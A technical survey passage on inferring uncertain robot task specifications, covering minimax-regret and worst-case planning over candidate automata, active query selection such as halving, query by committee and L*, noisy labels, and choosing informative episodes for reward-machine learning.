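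Most of the benefit came from the first few extra candidates. Three formulas reduced the violations from 10,080 to 13, although the true formula was not among them, so together they must have covered the rule that the most probable one lacked. Using all 25 instead of four made the machine nearly seven times as large for no clear gain in safety. It also reduced variety, as the minimum-regret agent used fewer than a third of the 6,720 orders that the true task allows. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation, creativity and risk, though variety probably matters little when setting a table.

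Training on such a large product is easier than its size suggests because the combined machine's transitions are deterministic. The agent can therefore use each observed action to update its value estimates for all 3,025 machine states. Agents that did this in the experiment learned faster and more consistently.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Averages allow a plan to fail badly under an improbable candidate. Worst-case planning, or maximin, instead chooses the policy π whose value *V*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>π</sup> under its least favourable candidate *i* is highest. Minimax regret compares each value with *V*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>∗</sup>, the best that any policy could achieve under the same candidate:

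$$\text{maximin: }\ \max_{\pi}\min_i V_i^{\pi},\qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret: }\ \min_{\pi}\max_i\left(V_i^{*}-V_i^{\pi}\right).$$

For the robot with one cup, both rules recommend choosing an office at random, with different probabilities.

| Criterion | Probability of going north | Success if north is right | Success if south is right | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
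| Minimum regret | 0 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Maximin | 2/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Minimax regret | 1/3 | 17% | 67% | 37% |

Under maximin, the robot goes north more often to compensate for the slippery floor. Under minimax regret, a failure when north is right counts for less, because regret is measured against the best possible plan, and no plan could succeed more than 50% of the time in that case.

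*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) developed minimax regret for agents with an imprecise reward function and no memory of past events. In tests on random problems with ten states and five actions, the regret-based policies lost much less value under the true reward than maximin policies did. The exact computation was slow because it had to solve an integer program to find the worst reward function in a region of possible ones. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes the general problem as intractable.

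When there are finitely many candidate automata, a linear program can find a policy that minimizes maximum regret. On the product of the environment and all the candidates, a policy's value under each candidate is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so the program has one extra constraint per candidate. The product may be huge, though, and the program may return a policy that chooses some actions at random. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that an integer program can find the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

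The planner must choose the worst candidate once for the whole run. Regan and Boutilier warn that choosing it again at each step would make the imagined adversary too powerful. For example, the trace *ooco* satisfies both the second-stop automaton, which gives its reward on the second event, and the coffee automaton, which gives its reward on the fourth. Because the two rewards never fall on the same step, a step-by-step worst case gives this run a value of 0.

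Even so, the step-by-step version did better in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), where a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. In its gridworld experiments, the designer wrote the reward for a map without lava, which left the reward for lava undetermined. The robot sampled possible reward functions and planned for the worst of them, and so avoided lava. Taking the worst case over the whole run works only if a single sample gets every kind of terrain right, which rarely happens with few samples, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one good sample per kind of terrain. In a pass-or-fail task, success depends on the whole run, so a planner can't split the problem this way.

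Some rules fall between the average and the worst case. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst part of the posterior. The robot with one cup would use the maximin mixture if that part is less than 90% of the posterior, and would always go south if it is more. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

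### When caution blocks every plan

Adding one candidate can leave a worst-case planner unable to distinguish between plans. Suppose the robot has already visited the office, but success may not be permanent, so all 54 three-state candidates for Sample A remain. For every trace that begins with *o*, at least one candidate rejects it. Every fixed plan therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and the planner ranks *oco* no higher than standing still, although *oco* satisfies most of the candidates.

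*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) found the same problem with physical constraints. Demonstrations in a cluttered home leave so many possible obstacles that usually no path avoids them all. The paper's planner looks for a path that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε under the current belief, and replans as the robot senses more. This rule limits the probability of failure, unlike the chance-constrained criterion for formulas. Earlier, *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) noted that a vehicle that has to allow for every possible destination of every pedestrian may be unable to complete its task.

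Minimax regret solves part of this problem. If a candidate requires an event that can't occur in this building, every policy has zero regret under it, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under maximin, the same candidate makes all policies equally bad. But minimax regret ignores probabilities. If the south office had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.4, the robot with one cup would still go there two thirds of the time.

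A planner can drop improbable candidates before considering the worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that adds models of its world in order of probability, most probable first, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then maximises its worst-case value over those models. With β = 0.95, the agent would ignore a possible south office if its probability were 0.001, but consider it if its probability were 0.4. The cut-off can also exclude many improbable candidates that together pose a substantial risk. If one candidate with probability 0.8 permits an action and 20 candidates with probability 0.01 each forbid it, an agent with β = 0.75 considers only the first and overlooks a 20% chance of breaking a rule.

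Caution also protects only against candidates in the set. For example, the plan *ocoo* fails if the true task is the earlier four-state rule about visiting the office without coffee. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is in the agent's class, and *Inverse Reward Design* makes a similar assumption about its reward functions. That paper also points out that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones.

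### Uncertain tasks and uncertain environments

Recent research on robust planning has concentrated on uncertainty about the environment. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) plans for one known formula when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) also assumes a known formula, but the locations of the places it mentions are unknown. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) calculates expected rewards for an agent that knows its reward machine but does not know the machine's current state because its sensors are noisy.

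Much work on shields, programs that block an agent's action if it could lead to a violation, also assumes a fixed specification. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield keeps the agent safe with high confidence while the agent is still learning the transition probabilities, but the safety formula is fixed. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) comes closer to the problem of several tasks because it handles a family of safety rules that differ in their parameters. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces constraints jointly across a finite set of sampled models of the environment's dynamics. One could sample tasks in the same way.

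A shield for several candidate tasks would have to consider them together. If the candidates contain only prohibitions, it can enforce all of them. If they also contain goals, checking each candidate separately isn't enough. Suppose the robot has two cups, and its battery lasts for two deliveries, or only one if it takes a detour. One candidate requires a north delivery and another requires a south delivery. Before the detour, the robot can satisfy both. After it, the robot can satisfy either candidate but not both, so a shield that checks them separately would still allow the detour.

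### Stopping to ask

Asking someone who knows the task can resolve a conflict that no planning rule can. If the robot with one cup asks which office is right, its probability of success rises from 40% to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to a mentor if its worst-case value is 0. Here, every deterministic plan has a worst-case value of 0 if the agent keeps both candidates. The agent may also defer if the mentor seems likely to achieve much more. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. The proof assumes that the true rewards always stay above some positive number, so it doesn't cover a task where the reward is 0 until the agent succeeds.

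Translating natural-language instructions into formulas raises the same choice between planning and asking. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) considers the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may have to avoid *A* in either case, or only on the way to *C*. The paper's program keeps both formulas with a plausibility score for each, and the paper suggests showing the user a trajectory for each reading. Here the robot might not need to ask, because any path that reaches *B* or *C* in time and avoids *A* throughout satisfies both readings. It would need to ask only if avoiding *A* were impossible or difficult.

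*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula step by step and, when it needs help, asks the user to choose. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses past examples to produce sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't limit the probability that a formula the robot accepts and executes is wrong. A robot could have the right formula in its set 95% of the time and still execute a wrong formula from that set.

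A robot can also wait to ask until the candidates require different actions. *TATIC* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, checks whether the current state and history determine the next target. If two targets remain, it measures the ambiguity by entropy. A robot that starts Sample A's task from scratch can fetch coffee and then go to the office under all 54 candidates, so it has no reason to ask. The robot with one cup has to ask before the routes to the two offices separate.

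## Choosing which trace to have labelled

When a robot asks which office is right, it uses a teacher's knowledge to choose between candidate automata. Suppose the teacher will label any trace the learner proposes, including traces that no robot has produced. Each request for a label is a membership query. A person will answer only a limited number of queries, so the learner should propose traces whose labels eliminate as many candidates as possible.

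### Halving the version space

A trace *w* divides the candidates into *N*<sub>+</sub>(*w*) that accept it and *N*<sub>−</sub>(*w*) that reject it. The teacher's label eliminates one of the two groups. The halving rule chooses the trace for which the larger group is smallest:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w \max\big(N_+(w),\,N_-(w)\big).$$

A learner that can always split *N* candidates as evenly as possible needs at most log₂ *N* labels, rounded up, which is the minimum derived earlier.

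For Sample A with permanent success, six candidates remain. The trace *oo* splits them three against three, and *cc* and *cco* do the rest.

| *oo* | *cc* | *cco* | The task succeeds as soon as |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | accepted | not needed | any event has followed a coffee |
| rejected | rejected | accepted | an office visit has followed a coffee |
| rejected | rejected | rejected | an office visit has followed an odd number of coffees |
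| accepted | accepted | not needed | two events of any kind have happened |
| accepted | rejected | accepted | an office visit has come second or later |
| accepted | rejected | rejected | an office visit has come in an even-numbered place |

The learner needs at most three labels, and 2.67 on average if the candidates are equally probable. Since log₂ 6 is about 2.58, no other choice of traces can guarantee fewer than three.

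If the candidates have different weights, the learner can instead maximise the expected information gain, which is the average drop in the entropy of the posterior:

$$I(w)=H(A\mid S)-p\,H(A\mid S, w\text{ accepted})-(1-p)\,H(A\mid S, w\text{ rejected}),$$

where *p* is the posterior predictive probability that the task accepts *w*. If labels are always correct, this simplifies to the entropy of the label, *H*(*w*). With equal weights, *oo* is worth 1 bit and *oco*, which only one candidate rejects, is worth 0.65.

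The best trace to ask about can depend on the prior. Under the loop-favouring prior, the coffee automaton has a probability of 45% and labelling *oo* gives only 0.81 bits. The best trace is *oocc*, two office visits followed by two coffees, which gives 0.97 bits. If the teacher rejects it, only the coffee automaton and the odd-number automaton remain, and labelling *cco* distinguishes them. Starting with *oocc* takes 2.4 labels on average, compared with 2.8 for *oo*.

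Sometimes no trace gives a good split. If the task is impossible, the teacher rejects every trace. As in the earlier example of a robot that always fails, for each of the 511 traces of up to eight events, the class of DFAs with at most ten states over *c* and *o* contains one that accepts only that trace. The learner needs at least 511 labels to rule out all of these DFAs, even though about 55 bits are enough to specify any DFA in the class.

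### A committee instead of the full list

The halving rule requires counting the candidates that accept an input and those that reject it. *Query by Committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, proposed estimating this split from a sample. The learner draws 2*k* hypotheses at random from the version space and looks for an input that *k* of them accept and *k* reject. After the teacher labels this input, the learner draws a new committee. As *k* grows, the method approaches exact halving, which gives one bit of information per question.

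"Query by Committee" analyses two simple problems. In the first, the learner must find a number between 0 and 1, and the teacher says whether each guess is too high or too low. In the second, the learner is a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the sum. With random questions, the information gained per question shrinks towards zero as the learner improves, and the error falls only as an inverse power of the number of labels. When the questions are chosen because a committee of learners disagrees on the answers, the gain per question levels off above zero and the error falls exponentially.

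Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that a committee of two is enough for this exponential fall if the information gain stays above a positive bound. Automata do not always meet this condition. For example, if the candidates are 511 DFAs that each accept a single trace and one that rejects everything, all equally probable, the first question can gain at most 0.02 bits.

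A committee of two also gives little information about how evenly the candidates split on a trace. Two members drawn independently from the six candidates disagree on *oo* half of the time and on *oco* 28% of the time, so they tend to find the better question, *oo*. But when they disagree on a trace, the learner can't tell whether the other candidates are evenly split or nearly unanimous.

Seung and colleagues drew random inputs until the committee members disagreed on one, and the wait grew in inverse proportion to the error. With automata, the learner can avoid this wait by searching directly for a distinguishing trace. The learner still has to draw the members from the whole version space, which is harder than finding the trace. If all the members made the same early merge, comparing them cannot show that the merge is uncertain.

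### Evolving the candidates and the questions

An early application to DFAs came from Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*. Their estimation-exploration algorithm alternates between two evolutionary searches. The first evolves two separate populations of DFAs. It favours those that label more of the known traces correctly and, among equals, those that use fewer states. The second search evolves traces. If *a*(*w*) of *k* candidates accept the trace *w*, its fitness is

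$$f(w)=1-2\left|\tfrac12-\frac{a(w)}{k}\right|.$$

The target then labels the fittest trace, and the cycle begins again.

In the experiments, *k* was 2, one candidate from each population, so *f* is 1 if the two candidates disagree about a trace and 0 if they agree. With no values in between, the evolutionary search has no gradient to follow. Bongard and Lipson expected more populations to help. Ly and Lipson (2014), in *Optimal Experiment Design for Coevolutionary Active Learning*, later chose experiments using a measure based on information theory. This required 21% fewer experiments than their baselines, but the models were algebraic formulas, not automata.

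Bongard and Lipson tested their algorithm on 3,720 random DFAs with 4, 8, 16 or 32 states, though only 120 had 32 states. All methods received the same number of labels, which ranged from 163 to 3,276 for the 32-state DFAs. The algorithm was the most accurate method on 4-state DFAs. It was about as accurate as a hill-climbing method on DFAs with 8 and 16 states, and about as accurate as evidence-driven state merging on those with 32.

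The cleanest test of whether choosing traces helps compares the active algorithm with a passive version that asked for labels on random traces. The active version found a perfect automaton more often. The passive version was the weakest of the four methods on all targets with more than four states, so the active version's choice of traces compensated for a mediocre search.

Choosing traces should help most when the target accepts few of them, as in most tasks. One standard test language accepts 2.4% of strings, so collecting 100 accepted examples at random takes about 4,170 labels. A trace on which two fairly accurate candidates disagree is much more likely than a random one to be accepted by the target. For 32-state targets, the chosen traces had a more even mix of labels than random ones.

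Bongard and Lipson also generated 15 targets that accepted between 10% and 50% of traces. On an eight-state target that accepted 10%, with a fifth of all traces labelled, state merging averaged 62% accuracy and the active learner 93%. A learner that rejected every trace would have scored about 90%, so the active learner's result is less impressive than it looks. The experiment also used only one target for each combination of size and acceptance rate, and only one variant of state merging.

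### Comparing one formula with all its rivals

Roy and Huang keep the entire version space in memory, using LTLf formulas instead of DFAs. Their program builds every formula up to a size limit out of smaller ones and keeps those that fit the labels. Size here means the number of operators and events in the formula. The smallest consistent formula becomes the hypothesis, and the learner then repeats these steps:

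1. Pick another formula from the version space as a rival.
2. Find a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If none exists, drop the rival without asking anything.
3. Ask the teacher to label the trace, and delete every formula that the label contradicts.
4. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, make the rival the new hypothesis.

Each answer eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every formula equivalent to the one eliminated. If the class contains the target and describes *M* different languages, the learner needs at most *M* − 1 questions after its initial sample. When an environment limits which traces are feasible, two languages count as one in *M* if no feasible trace distinguishes them. The bound is very loose because a typical answer eliminates far more than one language.

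The tests used 36 target formulas and a program as the teacher. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any sequence over three propositions. The other 16 came from four small gridworlds: an office, a taxi task and two rooms with a locked door. In the gridworlds, the learner could ask only about feasible traces. Each target had five runs, and each run began with ten labelled random traces.

When the learner compared the hypothesis with every rival, all 180 runs found a formula equivalent to the target. Roy and Huang report an average of 6.2 further questions on free traces and 2.5 in environments. The second figure is probably too low, because it is the average total number of labels minus ten, and some environment runs used only five, perhaps because repeated traces in the initial sample counted once.

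Larger targets needed more labels. The average total was 10.6 for free targets of size 2 and 20.9 for those of size 7. The size-7 runs generated 3.9 million formulas on average, which would take about 22 even splits to reduce to one. Many of those formulas are equivalent, so the numbers of labels and splits are not strictly comparable, but the learner was clearly eliminating many formulas per label.

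### The shortcut that compares only three rivals

Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that takes less work than comparing every rival. In each round, the learner compares the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. The table shows how often the shortcut succeeded, and the average number of labels when the learner compared all rivals instead.

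| Rivals compared first | Shortcut: free runs solved, of 100 | Shortcut: environment runs solved, of 80 | All rivals: labels, free | All rivals: labels, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | 92 | 40 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| most similar to the hypothesis | 64 | 40 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| least similar to the hypothesis | 100 | 41 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| those with the most even split | 100 | 64 | 15.7 | 12.4 |

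Every failure occurred because none of the three rivals on the shortlist led to a question, although other formulas in the version space still differed from the hypothesis. This is likely when the most similar rivals come first, because they are often the same requirement written differently. In the office world, with the smallest rivals first, the shortcut solved only 5 of 35 runs. It saved at most four questions on average, which is too few to justify returning the wrong task.

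Choosing traces that split the surviving formulas evenly made the shortcut more reliable, but it hardly reduced the number of questions when the learner compared all the surviving formulas. On free traces, the learner needed half a label fewer with this halving rule. After ten random labels, almost any trace that separates two surviving formulas probably eliminates many others too.

Random tests can catch some of the failures afterwards. If a fixed hypothesis agrees with the teacher on *P* independent random traces, then at confidence level 1 − δ its error on such traces is at most ln(1/δ)/*P*. With 60 tests and δ = 5%, this bound is 5%. Sixty tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses on free traces but only 3 of the 135 in environments, where 300 tests exposed only 21.

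The hypotheses that passed the tests were wrong on at most 0.2% of random episodes, which is consistent with the bound. But an agent trained on such a hypothesis does not act at random, so the hypothesis may have a different error rate on the agent's episodes.

### The cost of storing every formula

Raising the size limit by one multiplies the number of formulas by about eight. With a limit of 8, runs took about eight seconds. With a limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. At that rate of growth, a limit of 10 would take roughly 27 GB, more than the 24 GB on Roy and Huang's computer. They also set the limit to one more than the target's true size, and a real learner would not know that size.

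A SAT solver can represent the version space without storing every automaton in it. With a limit of 9, this reduced memory use to 0.6 GB, but only 2 of 8 runs finished within ten minutes, and none did with a limit of 10. For size-7 targets with a limit of 8, the solver was slower than enumeration, taking 22.4 seconds compared with 8.8.

In all 16 runs with limits of 9 and 10, the solver-based learner already had a correct hypothesis and spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings of formulas it had already dealt with. A formula has a separate encoding for each permitted numbering of its parts, just as an automaton has a separate encoding for each renaming of its states. Roy and Huang did not add clauses to remove these duplicates, so the comparison may understate what a solver can do.

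### Asking which of two traces is better

People may find it easier to compare two traces than to judge one. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that comparisons are more accurate than labels but less informative. (This is not the Shah who proposed the planning criteria in the previous section.) The paper assumes only that the teacher never prefers a failed trace to a successful one. If the teacher says that *v* is better than *w*, the learner can eliminate every candidate that accepts *w* and rejects *v*.

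Suppose the teacher compares *oo* and *cc* for the six candidates.

| Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| *cc* is better | 4 |
| *oo* is better | 5 |
| they are equally good | 3 |
| they cannot be compared | 6 |

Labelling *oo* always leaves three candidates. Comparisons alone can't distinguish all tasks, since any set of them is consistent with both a task that accepts every trace and one that rejects every trace.

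A SAT-based learner can include comparisons with one more kind of clause. In the notation of the DFA encoding, if the teacher prefers *v* to *w*, then for all automaton states *i* and *j*

$$x_{w,j}\land x_{v,i}\;\rightarrow\;(z_j\rightarrow z_i).$$

So if *w* ends in an accepting state, *v* must too.

At each step, the learner finds up to two consistent candidates and a few traces that distinguish them. From these traces, it forms the label request and the comparison request that would each leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. It then chooses between the two based on their cost and how useful each kind of request has been so far.

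Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small DFAs. When one label counted as much as eight comparisons, the learner used 4.2 labels and 9.1 comparisons for the fifth language, instead of the 11.4 labels it needed without comparisons. That is a good exchange if comparisons are easier than labels. For the seventh language, it saved 6.5 labels but asked for 78.7 comparisons, which few people would tolerate. They had also designed the teacher's preferences by hand to be informative.

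### Questions about a different world

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) starts from one demonstration and a sentence describing the task. It assumes that the user stops as soon as the task is complete and takes no unnecessary actions, so the learner can treat every version of the demonstration that ends early or omits an action as a failure.

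From the single demonstration *co*, these assumptions produce exactly the four labels of Sample A, but they can also produce false labels. If someone looks into the office before fetching coffee, the demonstration is *oco*, and leaving out the first office visit gives *co*. The learner would then mark *co* as a failure even though it completes the task.

Their program, LtlTalk, generates a limited number of candidate formulas that fit these labels and the sentence. To distinguish between two candidates, it constructs a robot behaviour and a world in which to show it. In one example, a user asks the robot to take one red item from a certain tile, and four formulas remain.

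LtlTalk first shows a robot taking a green item from the tile. The user rejects this, which eliminates the formula that allows any colour. LtlTalk then shows a robot taking one of two red items without crossing water, and the user accepts. This eliminates the formula that requires taking every red item and the one that requires crossing water, leaving one of the four candidates.

Gavran and colleagues report that most tasks took fewer than four such questions and less than 20 seconds. Changing the world can also reveal differences that don't appear in the original world. The weakness, as Roy and Huang point out, is that the short list may not include the correct formula.

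### L*: questions without a list of candidates

Angluin's L* (1987), the best-known algorithm for learning a DFA from questions, fills in a table of labels instead of keeping a list of candidates. The table has a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation, and prefixes with identical rows become one state. This relies on the fact that two prefixes can share a state exactly if every continuation gives them the same label.

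L* also needs equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes an automaton and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a trace that the automaton mislabels. Suppose the coffee automaton is the target. The learner asks about ε, *c* and *o*, and the teacher rejects all three. The learner proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample *co*.

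Since *co* succeeds and *o* fails, the continuation *o* shows that *c* and ε lead to different states. The learner adds a column for *o* and fills in the table. The table now contains eleven traces: the four of Sample A and the seven listed earlier that determine the free transitions of a three-state DFA. Its rows give the coffee automaton, and a second equivalence query confirms it.

For a target with *n* states, L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries, and the number of labels it needs is polynomial in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample. L* can learn a ten-state DFA without considering the 10<sup>16</sup> others of that size. But it doesn't use a prior, a restriction to LTLf or a limit on the number of states to reduce the number of questions. The version-space learner began with four labels and the assumption that success is permanent, and needed only three more labels.

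Equivalence queries make this efficiency possible. If the task is impossible, L* proposes the right automaton after three labels and the teacher confirms it, whereas a learner with only membership queries needs at least 511 labels for the ten-state class. But Bongard and Lipson point out that a real system can classify an input without being able to determine whether a model of it is correct. A person who can't write the specification may not be able to check one either. The usual substitute for equivalence queries is random testing, which missed most wrong hypotheses in the gridworlds above.

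Shah and colleagues compared their method with L* on a robot task about recharging. L* used 11 labels and two equivalence queries. Their learner used fewer than 11 labels once a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, but it needed more questions overall and also relied on equivalence queries. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues extend L* with a language model and expert demonstrations. They report that the natural-language input greatly reduces the data needed.

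### Wrong answers

An efficient series of questions has no redundant answers that could expose a mistake. In the table for *oo*, *cc* and *cco*, every combination of answers matches a candidate. If the teacher mislabels *oo* for the coffee task, the learner returns the second-stop automaton and finds no contradiction. With an error rate of 10%, the chance that all three labels are correct is 73%.

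The information gain can take such errors into account. If each label is wrong with probability η, then

$$I(w)=H(q)-H(\eta),\qquad q=p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta,$$

where *H* of a probability is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. At η = 0.1, a label for *oo* is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Asking about each trace three times and taking the majority answer raises the 73% to 92%, but takes nine questions. This works only if the errors are independent. A teacher who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

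Shah and colleagues use the SAT solver to find a set of answers that contradict each other, then drop or correct them. In their test, a higher error rate led to more questions. The method depends on such contradictions, and the three labels above contain none. Roy and Huang leave wrong labels to future work but tested wrong hints, such as the teacher naming a requirement that the task doesn't have. When the learner used the hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, it still solved every run. When it used them to restrict the search, it solved between 54% and 74% of runs, because the restricted class could contain a formula that fitted the labels but did not match the target.

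### A target outside the class

A learner that asks only about traces on which its candidates disagree never tests the traces on which they agree. Suppose the true task is the four-state rule under which visiting the office without coffee causes permanent failure, but the learner considers only the six three-state candidates. The teacher rejects *oo* and *cc* and accepts *cco*, so the learner returns the coffee automaton, which is consistent with all three answers. The learner never asks about *oco* because every candidate left after the first answer accepts it, although the true task rejects it.

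The learner can guard against this by also asking about some traces that all the candidates label the same way. The coffee automaton mislabels 4 of the 16 four-event traces under the true rule, so ten random traces of that length would expose the error 94% of the time. Random traces are less effective when the difference is rare, as it was in the gridworlds. The learner can also allow a fourth state before it stops. The larger class contains the true rule, which disagrees with the coffee automaton on *oco*, so the next question would be about that trace.

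## Running an episode to tell candidate tasks apart

If no teacher is available to label traces, the agent has to produce an informative trace itself and learn from the reward. It may fail to produce the trace it wants, because it has to reach the office and the coffee machine in the right order and its actions may fail. A test can also waste an episode or break something.

### Planning to reach a disagreement

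The agent can run two candidate reward machines alongside the environment, so that a joint state ⟨*s*, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>⟩ records the environment state and both machine states. The machines read the same event at each step. If they output different rewards, the reward that the agent actually receives rules out at least one of them. The agent therefore plans to reach such a step. Its highest probability of doing so within *t* steps is

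$$V_t(s,u_1,u_2)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sigma_1(u_1,\ell)\neq\sigma_2(u_2,\ell)\\ V_{t-1}\big(s',\delta_1(u_1,\ell),\delta_2(u_2,\ell)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ℓ = *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the event, δ<sub>*i*</sub> and σ<sub>*i*</sub> give machine *i*'s next state and reward, and *V*<sub>0</sub> = 0.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same process in a proof in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*. Their process combines the environment with the true machine and the learner's hypothesis, and moves to a special counterexample state whenever the two machines give different rewards. An agent can't plan with this process because it doesn't know the true machine, but it can if a second candidate replaces the true machine.

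Episodes have to be long enough to reach the disagreement. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) proves an upper bound on the length needed that grows exponentially with the number of environment states. For 108 states and two three-state machines, the bound is about 2.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps. Removing loops between repeated joint states, as in the earlier proof about policy-equivalent machines, lowers it to 108 × 3 × 3 = 972.

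With more than two candidates, the agent should maximise expected information rather than the probability of disagreement, because the route most likely to produce a disagreement may be less informative. Suppose one route always produces a trace on which one of 20 equally probable candidates differs from the rest. Another route splits the candidates evenly half of the time and produces no disagreement otherwise. The first route gives 0.29 bits on average, while the second gives 0.5.

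The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With 108 environment states and three-state machines, five candidates give up to 26,244 joint states and ten give up to about 6.4 million. Using a committee of two or three candidates keeps the planning problem small, but it gives little information about how evenly an episode would split the full set.

Planning also requires the environment's transition probabilities. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) proves a result on reward-free learning, in which an agent first explores without rewards and can then plan for any reward function it is later given. The agent could learn the transition probabilities from this exploration, but it cannot tell the candidate tasks apart without rewards.

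### One episode in place of several labels

If the agent sees a reward at every step, one episode labels every prefix of its trace. Take the six candidates for Sample A with permanent success, and suppose the robot visits the coffee machine twice and then the office twice (*ccoo*).

| First reward | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| at the second coffee | any event after a coffee; any two events |
| at the first office visit | the coffee automaton; the second-stop automaton |
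| at the second office visit | an office visit in an even-numbered place |
| never | an office visit after an odd number of coffees |

This episode gives 1.92 bits of information if the candidates are equally probable, and I found no better one when counting by hand. If two candidates remain, an episode that begins with *oo* distinguishes them. The robot therefore needs at most two episodes, and 1.67 on average, compared with up to three labels from a teacher. But *ccoo* is not the best way to earn reward under any candidate, so an agent that only pursues reward has no reason to produce it.

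### Interactive robot training

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the informative run but a person judges it. The robot first infers a probability distribution over temporal-logic formulas from two demonstrations, using the clause template and size principle described earlier. It then repeatedly performs a run that it is unsure is acceptable, learns the person's verdict, and updates the distribution.

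To choose the run, the robot builds the same combined machine it would use to plan under the minimum-regret criterion. Each final state of this machine has a score *R* between −1 and 1, and a run ending there is acceptable with probability (1 + *R*)/2. The robot selects the final state whose score is closest to 0. It then replaces the machine's rewards with 1 for the selected state, 0 for states on a path to it, and −1 for all others, and learns a policy by ordinary Q-learning.

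The paper's example has the same structure and probabilities as the earlier one about visiting *W*<sub>1</sub> before *W*<sub>2</sub>. The stricter formula requires placing a plate and then a bowl, and the looser one, with probability 0.7, requires only the bowl. Placing both in order would satisfy both formulas and not help tell them apart, so the robot places only the bowl. A "yes" then makes the stricter formula very improbable, and a "no" makes the looser one very improbable.

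The robot selects the final state from the combined machine without checking whether it can reach that state in the environment. This causes no trouble on a table where it can place any object at any time, but in a building with one-way doors, the final state with the most uncertain label might be unreachable. The robot would avoid this problem if it gave every final state a reward equal to the entropy of its label and planned with those rewards.

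Shah and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a robot in a simulated world with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. All three began with two demonstrations. The active robot then performed between one and six runs of its own choice, a second robot performed random runs, and a third received further demonstrations instead. They ran 200 trials for each number of runs. To measure success, they divided the number of clauses that the learned and true formulas share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and averaged this over the final distribution.

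The active robot's distribution was closer to the true formula than those of the other two robots, and the gap widened with more runs. The robot that saw only demonstrations became about as confident as the active one but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it confident in rules that the task doesn't have. An acceptable run that breaks such a rule nearly eliminates that rule. The true formulas came from the learner's own prior and the simulated teacher never made a mistake, and both conditions favour the learner.

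They also ran a study in which 27 people taught a real robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 online. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three runs, and the robot then set the table three times without mistakes. The true formula was the most probable one for only 16 of the 27 participants, so planning for the whole distribution probably helped. No one taught by demonstration alone, so the study doesn't show how much the robot's questions contributed.

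### Learners that keep one hypothesis

Most reward-machine learners explore without comparing candidates. JIRP, by Xu, Gavran and colleagues, keeps one smallest reward machine and trains an agent on it by Q-learning. It stores an episode only if the rewards contradict the machine, and then infers a new smallest machine from all the stored episodes. In an office gridworld, JIRP reached optimal policies within 150,000 training steps, while two methods that did not infer a reward machine reached about 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps.

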